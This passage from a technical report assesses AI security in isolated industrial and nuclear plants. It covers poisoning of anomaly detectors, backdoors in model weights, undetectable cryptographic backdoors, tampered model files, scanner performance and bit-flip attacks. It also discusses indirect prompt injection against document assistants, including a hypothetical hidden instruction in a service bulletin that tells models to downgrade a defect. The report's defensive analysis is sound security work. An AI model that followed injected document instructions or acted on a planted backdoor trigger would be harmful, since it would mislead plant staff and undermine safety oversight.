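| Stage 1, rising slowly | None | 1 | 8 |
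| Stage 1, too high | 0.41 of 0.58 | 2 | 19 |
| Stage 1, too low | 0.41 of 1.21 | 1 | 32 |
| Stage 3, too high (first attack) | None | 1 | 15 |
| Stage 3, too high (second attack) | None | 1 | 5 |
| Stage 3, falling slowly | 0.55 of 0.89 | 3 | Failed |
| Stage 4, too low | 0.35 of 0.77, no poisoning needed | 11 | 39 |

With short windows, all seven attacks succeeded. They needed few samples, but each sample is a long stretch of falsified signal rather than one reading, so the attacks were harder than they appear. In tests on artificial signals, ten samples were as long as the whole original training set. The attacker would also have to keep falsifying the signal without an operator noticing, while ordinary drift gradually weakened the effect.

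The studies' results differ most on whether modelling extra signals protects the detector. In the 2020 study, modelling four signals in the first stage blocked two of the attacks there. The 2021 detector modelled the same four signals, but one or two samples were enough to poison it so that it missed new versions of those attacks. The team had also changed the detector's output range and retraining routine, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, and a plant cannot rely on extra signals alone.

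Other measures worked better. Longer windows forced the attacker to supply more samples and lowered the detector's average F1 score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The alarm threshold, normally 0.2, could be as low as 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms. On artificial signals, one attack needed 62 samples when two detectors with different windows ran together, compared with 8 and 5 when each ran alone.

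Neither study used a running plant, and recorded data do not react to a false reading the way a controller does. If the controller in the tank example were holding the level steady, it would respond to a false reading of 54 cm by draining water. The reading would then return to 50 cm and stop moving the threshold, or, if the attacker held it at 54 cm, the tank would run visibly low. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical process that does react, and they stress that this reaction makes poisoning much harder.

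### How few bad records are enough

Research on large language models suggests that a very small number of poisoned records may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

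The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their percentage, so a rule such as "less than 1% of our data is unverified" does not protect against it. The figure of 250 does not apply to plant detectors, however. On artificial signals, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the training data. The difference is probably because a trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the backdoor. An attacker who wants to change what counts as a normal water level has to outweigh every clean record of that level.

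More recent work weakens the case for screening out bad records by how unusual they look. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (October 2026) describes an attack on controllers that engineers design from measured data. The screening test computes each record's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average, adjusted for the usual spread of the readings and the way they vary together. The attack changes the records without changing any of these distances, and a controller designed from the altered records can make the process significantly unstable. The attacker has to know the system's true behaviour and control the sensor channel while engineers collect the data, but can prepare the alteration in advance and apply it to readings as they arrive.

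### Defences and their costs

Freezing the model prevents attackers from corrupting it through retraining. But as plant data drifts away from the training data, an old detector may miss real attacks or raise so many false alarms that operators stop looking at them. Freezing also preserves the effects of any poisoned data used to train the model before installation.

A plant can update less often instead. In the tank example, one update every 18 months would spread the 38 steps over 57 years. But this works only if old data keep most of their weight. If each refit used only new data, the average would move by 4 cm at a time and the attacker would need just four updates, or six years. Less frequent updates would also leave the model out of date for longer.

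Signing records protects the archive. A device near the sensor uses a secret key to compute a code for each record, and the code no longer matches if the record is later changed. Together with a log of who added or relabelled what, this exposes someone who edits the historian, flips labels or alters a supplier's dataset in transit. Spirito and colleagues suggest tracking changes to training data with a blockchain, though an ordinary signed log would be enough if a single company controls the archive. Signing requires the plant to manage keys, and older controllers may lack the capacity for it. It does not correct honest labelling mistakes. It also does not stop the attacker in Kravchik's studies, because the device signs false sensor readings just as it signs true ones.

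Tests on trusted data catch cruder attacks. The plant stores a set of verified records where nobody can change them unnoticed, and tests every retrained model on them before use. In Sharma's trial on a small practice dataset, accuracy on separate test records fell steeply as the number of flipped labels increased, but accuracy on the training records stayed constant, so checking only training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

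In a targeted attack, the attacker designs the poison so that the model still behaves properly on clean data. Kravchik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it met this condition. Their poisoned detectors would pass a test that used only normal records, so the test set must also contain attacks, preferably ones resembling what an intruder would want to hide. The trusted records also become outdated. After a refuelling or a change of equipment, engineers have to collect and verify new ones, and until they finish, they have no independent standard for judging the retrained model.

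If a plant compares each retrained model with older versions, it has to include one that engineers trust, not just the previous one. In the tank example, each week's threshold differs from the last by only 0.4 cm, which looks harmless. A rule that requires a review once the threshold has moved 3 cm from its original value would stop the attack in the eighth week. The rule would also halt legitimate drift, and someone would then have to measure the level at the tank by hand.

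Retraining a model can weaken the effects of earlier poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and Spirito and colleagues advise developers to retrain continuously for a similar reason. This advice is sound only if the new data are clean. A plant that retrains on unchecked records gives an attacker more chances to poison the model.

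## Tampered model files

A plant that imports finished models avoids retraining on its own records, but it has to trust everyone who handled the files before they arrived. For example, a supplier of a model for diagnosing pump faults might download a general model from a public repository, train it further on pump data, and convert it to a smaller format that suits the plant's computers. Engineers at the plant then test the model in the office and approve it. Someone copies it to a memory stick, scans the stick and carries it into the isolated network, where the file stays on a disk until a program loads it into memory.

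An attacker could alter the file at any of these stages. At the repository, the attacker might replace the original or post a copy under a nearly identical name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a popular repository, because it kept its customers' systems poorly separated. At the supplier, a member of staff could tamper with a model without breaking in. An intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of models by changing code. Engineers can easily overlook the conversion step if they test the large version but install the small one untested. At the plant, as Yockey observed, most models are stored unencrypted on a local disk.

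Tampering near the start of the supply chain can affect more plants. Early experiments on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive retraining for a different task, so a supplier that builds on a corrupted base model could pass the backdoor to all its customers. Tampering with the memory stick affects only one plant, but the office tests can't catch it because they have already finished.

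### Malicious code and malicious weights

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. Pickle is a common file format in Python, the language most machine-learning engineers use. A pickle file contains an object's data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file can install malware before the model has computed anything. Attackers have already placed models containing malicious code in a repository, according to Reese and colleagues.

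Safer file formats, the best known of which is safetensors, store only the names, dimensions and values of a model's weights. Loading these files doesn't run code, so an attacker would need a flaw in the loading program to run malicious code. But separate code specifies how the model's layers fit together, and an attacker can hide a backdoor there, for instance in the function that determines each node's output. Plant operators who require a safe format still have to review this code.

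A backdoor in the weights contains no code, so a safe file format does not keep it out. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in real attacks. For now, malicious code is the more likely danger to a plant, and it is much easier to stop.

### What ordinary security tools inspect

| Check | What it inspects | Malicious code in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
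|---|---|---|---|
| Virus scanner | Known malicious code and suspicious program behaviour | Often found, if the scanner can read the format | Missed |
| Application allowlist | Which programs may run | Blocks a new program, but can miss code running inside an approved one | Missed, because an approved program opens the file as data |
| Hash | Whether the file matches a reference copy | Found if added after the reference was made | Found if added after the reference was made |
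| Digital signature | Who issued the file and whether it has changed since | Found if added after signing | Found if added after signing |
| Network intrusion detection | Traffic between computers | Found if the code tries to communicate | Missed, because the model's answers look like ordinary traffic |

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key.

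If an intruder alters the weights on the supplier's server and the supplier then signs the file without noticing, the signature will still be valid when the plant checks it. A valid signature is good evidence that the supplier issued the file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the model behaves well.

Only a test of the model's behaviour could expose the change, and an acceptance test on ordinary data would not set off the backdoor.

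### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The usual method is a small change to normal training. The attacker takes clean records *x*ᵢ with their right answers *y*ᵢ, and makes copies *t*(*x*ᵢ) that carry the trigger. Every copy gets the answer *y*\* that the attacker wants. Training then looks for weights *w* that minimise

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*))² + Σ(*y*\* − *f*(*t*(*x*ᵢ); *w*))²

The first sum keeps the model accurate on normal readings, and the second creates the backdoor. A neural network usually has enough spare weights to meet both goals. The attacker may be able to use similar records instead of the original training data.

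*The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, explains that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the model will misbehave at random and make its users suspicious. Suppose a trigger requires six sensor readings to fall in narrow bands, each containing 5% of that sensor's normal values. If the readings varied independently, all six would do so in 0.05⁶ of records, or one in 64 million. At one record a second, that is about once in two years, and an acceptance test on 100,000 records would almost certainly not include the trigger. With only three readings, the chance would be one in 8,000, and the backdoor would activate about every two hours. Real readings vary together, so the true rates could be far from these.

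A trigger can also occur naturally. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. In a plant, the equivalent might be an operating state, such as a start-up after a long shutdown. The attacker would need no access to the plant after the model was delivered, though they would have little control over when the backdoor acted. An artificial trigger lets the attacker choose the moment, but someone has to falsify several readings inside the plant to produce it.

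### A backdoor in a reactor classifier

Kallie McLaren of Idaho State University tried this attack on nuclear data for the Idaho National Laboratory report by Spirito and colleagues. The target was a neural network that classified records from a reactor simulator as steady operation or a transient (a disturbance). Each record had 97 values, and the trigger changed 12 of them. Retraining the network required only 200 records, half with the trigger and half without.

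McLaren built two versions of the attack. The first made triggered records look like transients, which could lead operators to shut down a healthy reactor. The second made them look steady, which could hide a real disturbance. A run counted as a success only if the network still classified unaltered records accurately. Initially, the first version succeeded in about 75% of runs and the second in 50%. After a correction to the program, the first succeeded in all 12 further runs and the second in all six.

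It made little difference which 12 values the trigger changed, since randomly chosen sets also worked. The number of values mattered more, because triggers that changed only one to four gave inconsistent results and made the network less accurate on unaltered records. Results levelled off at about five or six values. A plant therefore can't rule out such a trigger by guarding only its few most important instruments, but an attacker who uses an artificial trigger has to control about half a dozen readings at once.

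The experiment was easier than a real attack in several ways. McLaren measured success on the attack's own training data and left tests on outside data for later work. The network had only two possible outputs. In preliminary tests on images with ten categories, retraining made the models noticeably worse on clean images, which an acceptance test could have detected. Early trials on a nearest-neighbour classifier gave poor results, partly because the method uses a neural network's weights to design the trigger. McLaren also did not test whether the triggered readings could occur together in a real reactor, so a physical consistency check might have exposed them.

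How a supplier builds its models probably makes little difference to this kind of risk. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) compared two versions of an experimental reactor control system, one with models tuned by hand and one with models selected by automated software. The two versions were about equally resilient across 18 attacks on the training data, live data and models.

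### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some backdoors may be impossible for even an expert to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations, each with its own assumptions.

The first proof applies to any classifier, but only against an inspector who can run the model but not look inside it. A dishonest supplier adds a hidden part that checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature, for instance in its least significant digits. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the paper's example, a bank's model approves any loan if the applicant changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key, an assumption that much of internet security also depends on. Under that assumption, no practical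 amount of testing would let an inspector without the key find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the honest one. An inspector who can read the weights might still find the part that checks signatures.

In the second proof, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the standard training method on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One, called random Fourier features, passes the inputs through randomly chosen waves and learns how to weight the results. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random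 weights. The paper leaves open whether the same kind of undetectable tampering is possible with other popular training methods.

If the assumptions hold, no scanner can certify that an arbitrary model is clean. This result concerns what a very skilled attacker could do, but an attacker who uses ordinary backdoor training may leave traces that a scanner can find.

A signature backdoor also looks hard to use in a plant. The attacker has to set the exact digits of several readings, which radio interference or a heated probe could not do, so they would have to alter the readings after a converter had digitized them. Rounding the readings before they reached the model would probably destroy the signature.

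Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can be made to survive it. They propose remedies that do not depend on detecting the backdoor. For example, the buyer could supply the random numbers and require the supplier to prove that it ran the training correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach suits a supplier that provides only computing power and does not choose the training method. For a small plant model, the buyer can instead obtain the training data and code, check them, and retrain the model with its own random numbers, a simpler option that the paper does not discuss.

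More recent theory limits what an attacker can hide by poisoning alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Kaneko argues that if a training program can turn a set of labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same program and obtain a model that recognises it too. An attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn this way.

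Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success rate and the accuracy of the defender's reconstruction both rose with more examples. Both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a secret that was hard to learn.

To use this result, a plant's defender needs examples of the trigger, and normally has none before an attack, so it would be most useful afterwards. If investigators could identify the historian records that set off the backdoor, they could work out the general rule and search for other times it was triggered. The argument also doesn't apply if someone edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, which are the methods used by the known cryptographic backdoors.

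### How well scanners work

The largest test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, an IARPA programme to find tampered models before deployment. From 2020, research teams wrote scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. Most scanners used one of two approaches.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. In some classifiers, for example, the attacker's target category has unusually large weights in the last layer, because many different inputs must be assigned to it when they contain the trigger. A simple outlier test can then identify that category. This test would not work on McLaren's reactor classifier, because it has only two categories and neither could be an outlier.

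In trigger inversion, the scanner searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the model switch to the same answer on many clean examples. If it finds a change that works too well, the model is suspect. This takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the more successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew.

The table shows the best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list. The score is the chance that the scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

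| Models scanned | Best score |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Language-processing models, five rounds from 2021 to 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Agents trained by trial and error in a simple game, 2023 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors for Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hackers' network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 |
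| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

These figures are from the best teams. Others did much worse, scoring as low as 0.61 on image classifiers. The lowest figure in the table is for the models most like those that monitor a plant's network. None of the rounds used industrial sensor readings, so a scanner's performance on a pump or reactor model is unknown.

A scanner that works on one kind of model may also fail on another. One weight-analysis method scored 0.96 or more in four rounds but only 0.52 on a later set of object detectors, where the best competing method scored 0.93. Reese and colleagues found that many scanners worked on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to other factors, such as trigger type and training settings.

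The perfect scores on large language models are also limited evidence, because the test was narrow. The winning scanner tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model gives the words that follow an unusually high probability. This method suits backdoors that always produce the same sentence, which the round used, and the official test set included only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In a round on smaller question-answering models, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the typical scanner's score by less than 0.05. Unreliable backdoors still matter because an attacker whose trigger appears every minute could accept one that works one time in three.

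Clean models can also appear tampered with, because they often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A small change that exploits such a shortcut can look just like a planted trigger. Plant models may be especially prone to this. In the heat-exchanger experiments by Roy and colleagues, changing a single reading could greatly shift the output of clean models, so a search for small changes with large effects would probably flag them.

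False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, as in one TrojAI round, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the scanner flags about 100 clean models and probably the bad one. That rate would be hard to manage in a huge public repository, but a plant that imports ten models a year would get only about one false alarm in that time, and could ask the supplier for an explanation or a fresh copy.

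Another drawback of weight analysis is that the scanner must be trained on similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. This may be manageable for small models. One method scored above 0.95 on simple image networks after training on just 20 example models, and a supplier of small plant models could probably train that many variants cheaply.

Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. In tests on street-sign classifiers, a simple method that deleted suspicious weights left the trigger working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method tested lowered the trigger's success to 7% and kept 98% accuracy on clean models. However, it needs a second network to correct the first one's internal signals while it runs, and that second network must first learn from known backdoored models.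 In one experiment on language models, extra safety training intended to remove bad behaviour sometimes hid the backdoor instead, by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

TrojAI began working on removing trojans from models because discarding a large, expensive model is often impractical. A plant with a small diagnostic model has less reason to attempt a repair. It can discard the file, go back to a trusted older model, and have the discarded one retrained on checked data.

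### Signing and component lists

Signatures work best when people sign the model at several stages. The supplier signs the model when training ends. The test team then signs the exact file it tested, after any conversion to a smaller format, and the plant's computer checks the test team's signature every time it loads the model. This check blocks a file that was swapped on the memory stick or the plant's disk, as well as any version that was never tested. The signature should cover the model's code and settings as well as its weights, because changing a setting, such as an alarm threshold, can do as much harm as changing a weight.

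An isolated computer can check signatures without a network connection if it holds the signer's public key. But if someone steals the signer's private key, someone has to bring that news into the isolated network so the plant knows to stop trusting signatures made with it. The plant also has to protect the computer that checks signatures, since an intruder who controls it can turn the check off.

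A component list for AI records what went into a model, as a software bill of materials does for a program. It names the base model and its version, the datasets, the software libraries and whoever trained the model, and it gives a hash for each file. If a repository announces that someone tampered with a base model, a plant with such lists can find within minutes which of its own models were built from it. Without them, engineers have to ask every supplier and hope that the suppliers know. Compiling a list doesn't involve inspecting the components for tampering, and a dishonest or careless supplier can leave something out.

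A buyer can at least use provenance records to find out whom to ask for the training data and code. Repeating the training with these gives much stronger evidence than a signature. The retrained weights may not match the supplier's exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding differences grow during training. The buyer can instead run both models on the same inputs and investigate any large disagreement, but this won't reveal a backdoor if the inputs don't contain its trigger. It is safer to install the retrained model and leave the supplier's copy outside the network.

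### Weights that change in memory

Checking a model file when it is loaded does not protect the weights once they are in memory. Most memory chips store each bit of a weight as an electric charge, and disturbing that charge can flip the bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the least significant bit of the weight 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Small controllers often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits the damage, but one flip can still turn 3 into −125.

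Attackers can cause such flips on purpose. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until charge leaks from neighbouring rows. In the laboratory, researchers have used this to make a model less accurate without changing the file on disk, so its hash and signature stayed the same.

This attack is unlikely to be a plant's main worry. The attacker must already be running a program on the same computer as the model, and must know which bits matter and where they are in memory. In an isolated network, someone with that much access would usually find it easier to replace the model file or falsify the readings. The attack is more plausible against a model that runs outside the plant on rented computers shared with other customers.

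Accidental bit flips probably deserve more attention. Ageing chips and radiation cause them, and a model in a controller near a reactor would be more exposed than one in an office. Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit errors and detects most double-bit errors. A program can also recompute the hash of the weights in memory every few minutes and reload the signed file if the hash has changed. For a model of a few megabytes, this takes a fraction of a second.

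## Language-model assistants in isolated plants

A plant's language model can go wrong because of something it reads, even when a signature proves that it is the file the test team approved and error-correcting memory keeps its weights intact. Plant assistants work from manuals, work orders and logs that many people wrote, and the model may treat a sentence in any of them as an instruction.

### How a document assistant works

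Most document assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that software searches for relevant text before the language model writes. The software first splits the plant's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an engineer types a question, the software computes its embedding *q* and compares it with the embedding *d* of each passage, commonly by

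*s* = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + …) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

which is close to 1 when the two lists are nearly proportional. It then takes the passages with the highest *s* and joins them with the developer's standing instructions and the engineer's question into one long text. The language model reads this text and writes an answer. Its weights stay the same, so the plant can add a new manual without retraining it.

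Other tools sort documents instead of answering questions. Staff who notice a problem file a condition report, which may concern anything from a broken office chair to a leak, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Experienced people have traditionally read every report, judged its importance and decided what to do. A sorting model reads the report and assigns it a category, a priority and a department.

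The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), now available to the whole US nuclear fleet, answers questions. Atomic Canyon (2026) says that NIVA's answers cite the source records, so an engineer can check them. A third tool, for troubleshooting, was due for a pilot by the end of 2026. This tool is meant to draft plans for degraded components, according to Austin (2026) in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). In the NIVA pilot, staff logged in through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and the partner organisations kept control of their own data.

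Nuclearn's first product, CAP AI, sorts condition reports. According to Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*, the company's tools also help write work orders and assess whether a plant change needs NRC approval. US law restricts who may see sensitive nuclear information, so many sites keep it on their own network. Nuclearn can install its software on those networks, and it serves other customers from its own machines in a Phoenix data centre. Nordic operators want local hosting too, and Energiforsk's *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (2025) assesses their need for chatbots that office staff could use on site.

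Neither company's language models control equipment. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's finding that both companies' models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

### Instructions inside ordinary documents

The language model receives its standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question as one text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing an instruction into a document. The instruction may be invisible to people, such as white text on a white page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority, because the document's author can direct the system without having the user's right to do so. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*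 (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieved text often overrode the system's own instructions.

Hosting the assistant on site does not stop attackers from misleading it through documents, because the plant brings documents in on purpose. A pump maker sends a revised manual, a contractor attaches a service record to a work order, or a technician types a log entry. Misleading text in any of these would pass a virus scanner because it contains no malicious code. Local hosting does stop outsiders from testing questions on the assistant, and a misled assistant with no outside connection cannot send documents to the attacker.

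A hostile passage can mislead a question-answering assistant only if a search retrieves it and the model then follows it. If the probability of retrieval is *r* and the probability that the model follows a retrieved passage is *f*, the attack succeeds with probability *r* × *f*. Experiments that place the hostile text directly in front of the model measure only *f*. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested both steps and found that malicious text could reliably rank as the most relevant result, even among many harmless documents. A large library therefore offers little protection by itself. World Nuclear News reports that Atomic Canyon has published FERMI, the family of search models behind NIVA, as open source. Both attackers and defenders can therefore study how such models rank passages, although the installed version may differ. A sorting model is more exposed because it reads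 every report it receives, so *r* is 1.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one malicious document reaches every user whose question retrieves it, and that a filter that inspects only users' questions will miss it. A doctored manual in one station's library would mislead staff at that station, while a doctored record in an industry-wide collection could mislead staff across the fleet. The industry-wide record is probably much harder to plant, since regulators and industry bodies publish most of NIVA's material.

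Researchers outside the nuclear industry have already hidden prompts in academic papers to get AI review systems to rate the papers favourably, as *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes.

### A defect report in the wrong pile

A hypothetical example shows how the same trick could affect maintenance. A technician finds a worn bearing in a fan that ventilates a storage building, files a condition report and attaches the maker's service bulletin. Someone has edited the bulletin to include a hidden line instructing language models to class such wear as cosmetic. The sorting model reads the report and the bulletin and assigns the lowest priority. Planners would normally have replaced the bearing within two weeks, but they schedule the job for the next quarter. In the sixth week the fan seizes, and the plant has to buy a motor as well as a bearing.

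Human review could catch the error, depending on which reports people review. De Chant (2025), in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, reports that plants choose how much Nuclearn's software automates, and that the software returns uncertain cases to staff. This is a sensible precaution against accidental errors, but it might not stop an injected instruction, which can make the model assign high confidence to the wrong category.

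A plant could also reread a random sample of the reports that the model handled alone. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening for each, and automatic screening of half. If staff reread a tenth of the 20 automated reports, they would spend half an hour a day and have a 10% chance of seeing the fan report. If the same bulletin had misdirected ten reports, staff would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Staff would need to read the technician's own words, because the model's summary could contain the same error. The technician might also notice that nobody has fixed the fan.

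The published accuracy figures do not show how well a sorter would resist such an attack. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* states that CAP AI serves about half the US fleet. In one case, it and a related tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, with 99.95% accuracy in "regulatory-critical decision support". If that accuracy applied to every automated report, about 17 of some 33,000 would have been wrong, which may well be fewer than tired staff would get wrong. But the figure comes from an investor and presumably describes ordinary reports. An attacker chooses which report goes wrong, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that the sorter would handle that report correctly.

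### How often injection succeeds

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates above 60% on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, across leading models that used several tools. It also cites tests of commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which the rates were 50% to 80%.

These numbers do not apply directly to a plant. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so the models they tested are far behind those of late 2026. A coding agent can also run commands, which gives an attacker more ways to succeed than a tool that writes an answer for an engineer. The numbers do show that developers could not rely on a model to ignore hostile text. A plant that installs a model and keeps it for years will not benefit from later improvements.

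One defence is to remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) score each retrieved page on its relevance to the question, on signs that someone has manipulated it to rank highly, and on how much it reads like an instruction. They quarantine pages that score above a threshold, set to remove at most 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. If an assistant retrieved ten clean pages per question and lost them independently at that rate, about one question in 20 would lose at least one legitimate page. An engineer looking for a warning about a valve would want to know that a page had been removed.

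The rate could be much higher in a plant. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 300 queries from SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, and scientific abstracts seldom tell the reader to do anything. Operating procedures consist largely of commands, such as "close the valve" or "stop the pump", so text that reads like an instruction is a poor sign of an attack there. The hostile pages in the test came from four families of attack that the team had used during development, and an attacker who wrote the text differently might get past the filter.

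### Assistants that read and agents that act

An injected instruction can make a read-only tool give a false answer, but a person still has to act on that answer. An agent can use other software, for example to change a record, order a part or send a command, so an injected instruction can take effect immediately. Some products fall between these two types.

| Tool | Output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
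| Document assistant, such as NIVA | An answer with citations | An engineer can open the sources before acting |
| Report sorter, such as CAP AI | A category and priority | Staff review it, or the plant's software files it automatically |
| Alarm diagnosis, such as Nuclearn's Equipment AI | A likely cause | An engineer decides, perhaps in a hurry |
| Agent with permission to change things | An altered record or a command | The change takes effect at once |

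A model that sorts items by priority has no connection to a valve, but assigning a priority is itself an action if nobody reviews the output. Security depends on whether a person checks the result before it takes effect.

Equipment AI, the alarm-diagnosis tool that Nuclearn launched in July, is closer to operations than IEEE Spectrum's description of the company's products suggests. A hidden instruction in an old work order might make it label a real alarm a nuisance, even if every sensor reading was accurate. An engineer who checked the sensor trend directly could still notice the problem.

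Ordinary access controls do not solve the problem for agents. NIVA's proposed design, as Austin presented it, includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to data sources and tools. Developers can use MCP for reading alone, so its presence does not mean that NIVA can change anything. When an agent has permission to make changes, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) warns that injected text can alter which tools it uses, and in what order, without breaking any access rule. For example, if an agent may close duplicate condition reports, hidden text could cause it to misidentify the fan report as a duplicate and close it. The access log would then record a permitted action by an authorised program. Withholding permission to close reports would prevent this, whatever the model read.

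Developers are now connecting language models to simulators of physical systems. In August, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for training reactor operators, announced plans for tools that would support operators' decisions and test proposed plant changes (Nuclearn, 2026). *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) reports that a University of Wyoming project will use a language model to link established programs that calculate how heat moves through nuclear fuel, pass data between them and catch common errors. Neither project gives a model control of a reactor, and CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

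A simulator is a safe place to test how such an agent behaves under attack, if the tests include hostile text and false readings as well as normal operation. In the engine study by Arunkumar and colleagues, false estimates of remaining life misled a language-model planner without any hidden instruction. An agent that reads both sensor data and documents could be deceived through either.

### Is paperwork safety work?

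Operators argue that these tools carry limited risk because they do not operate plant controls. Maureen Zawalick of PG&E, which owns Diablo Canyon, calls the plant's assistant a "copilot" rather than a "decision-maker", and estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) also quotes Atomic Canyon's Trey Lauderdale as saying there is "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant" at present. Faster paperwork may improve safety, since a shorter backlog lets staff deal with real defects sooner. Human screening is subjective and produces its own errors.

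Paperwork determines what people do to the plant. Plants use corrective action programmes to find problems, fix them and learn from them. EPRI, which publishes guidance on automating these programmes, calls them "a foundational block of a nuclear safety culture". A model that helps to assess whether a modification needs NRC approval also influences whether the regulator examines it at all.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) extend the argument to licensing. Engineers write licensing documents to reason about a plant's safety, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If a model generates the text, the engineers may skip the reasoning, and a tiny mistake can have cascading consequences. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that generative AI cannot make licensing faster and cheaper while serving these purposes.

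*U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* (Tomorrow's World Today) describes a US government test in which an AI tool called Gordian converted a large safety document into the format for a commercial licence. Gordian took one day instead of the usual four to six weeks, and flagged missing information. A specialist found that the result met professional standards. However, engineers had already done the safety reasoning in the original document, so the test does not show that a model can replace that work. The article also does not mention any hostile text in the source material.

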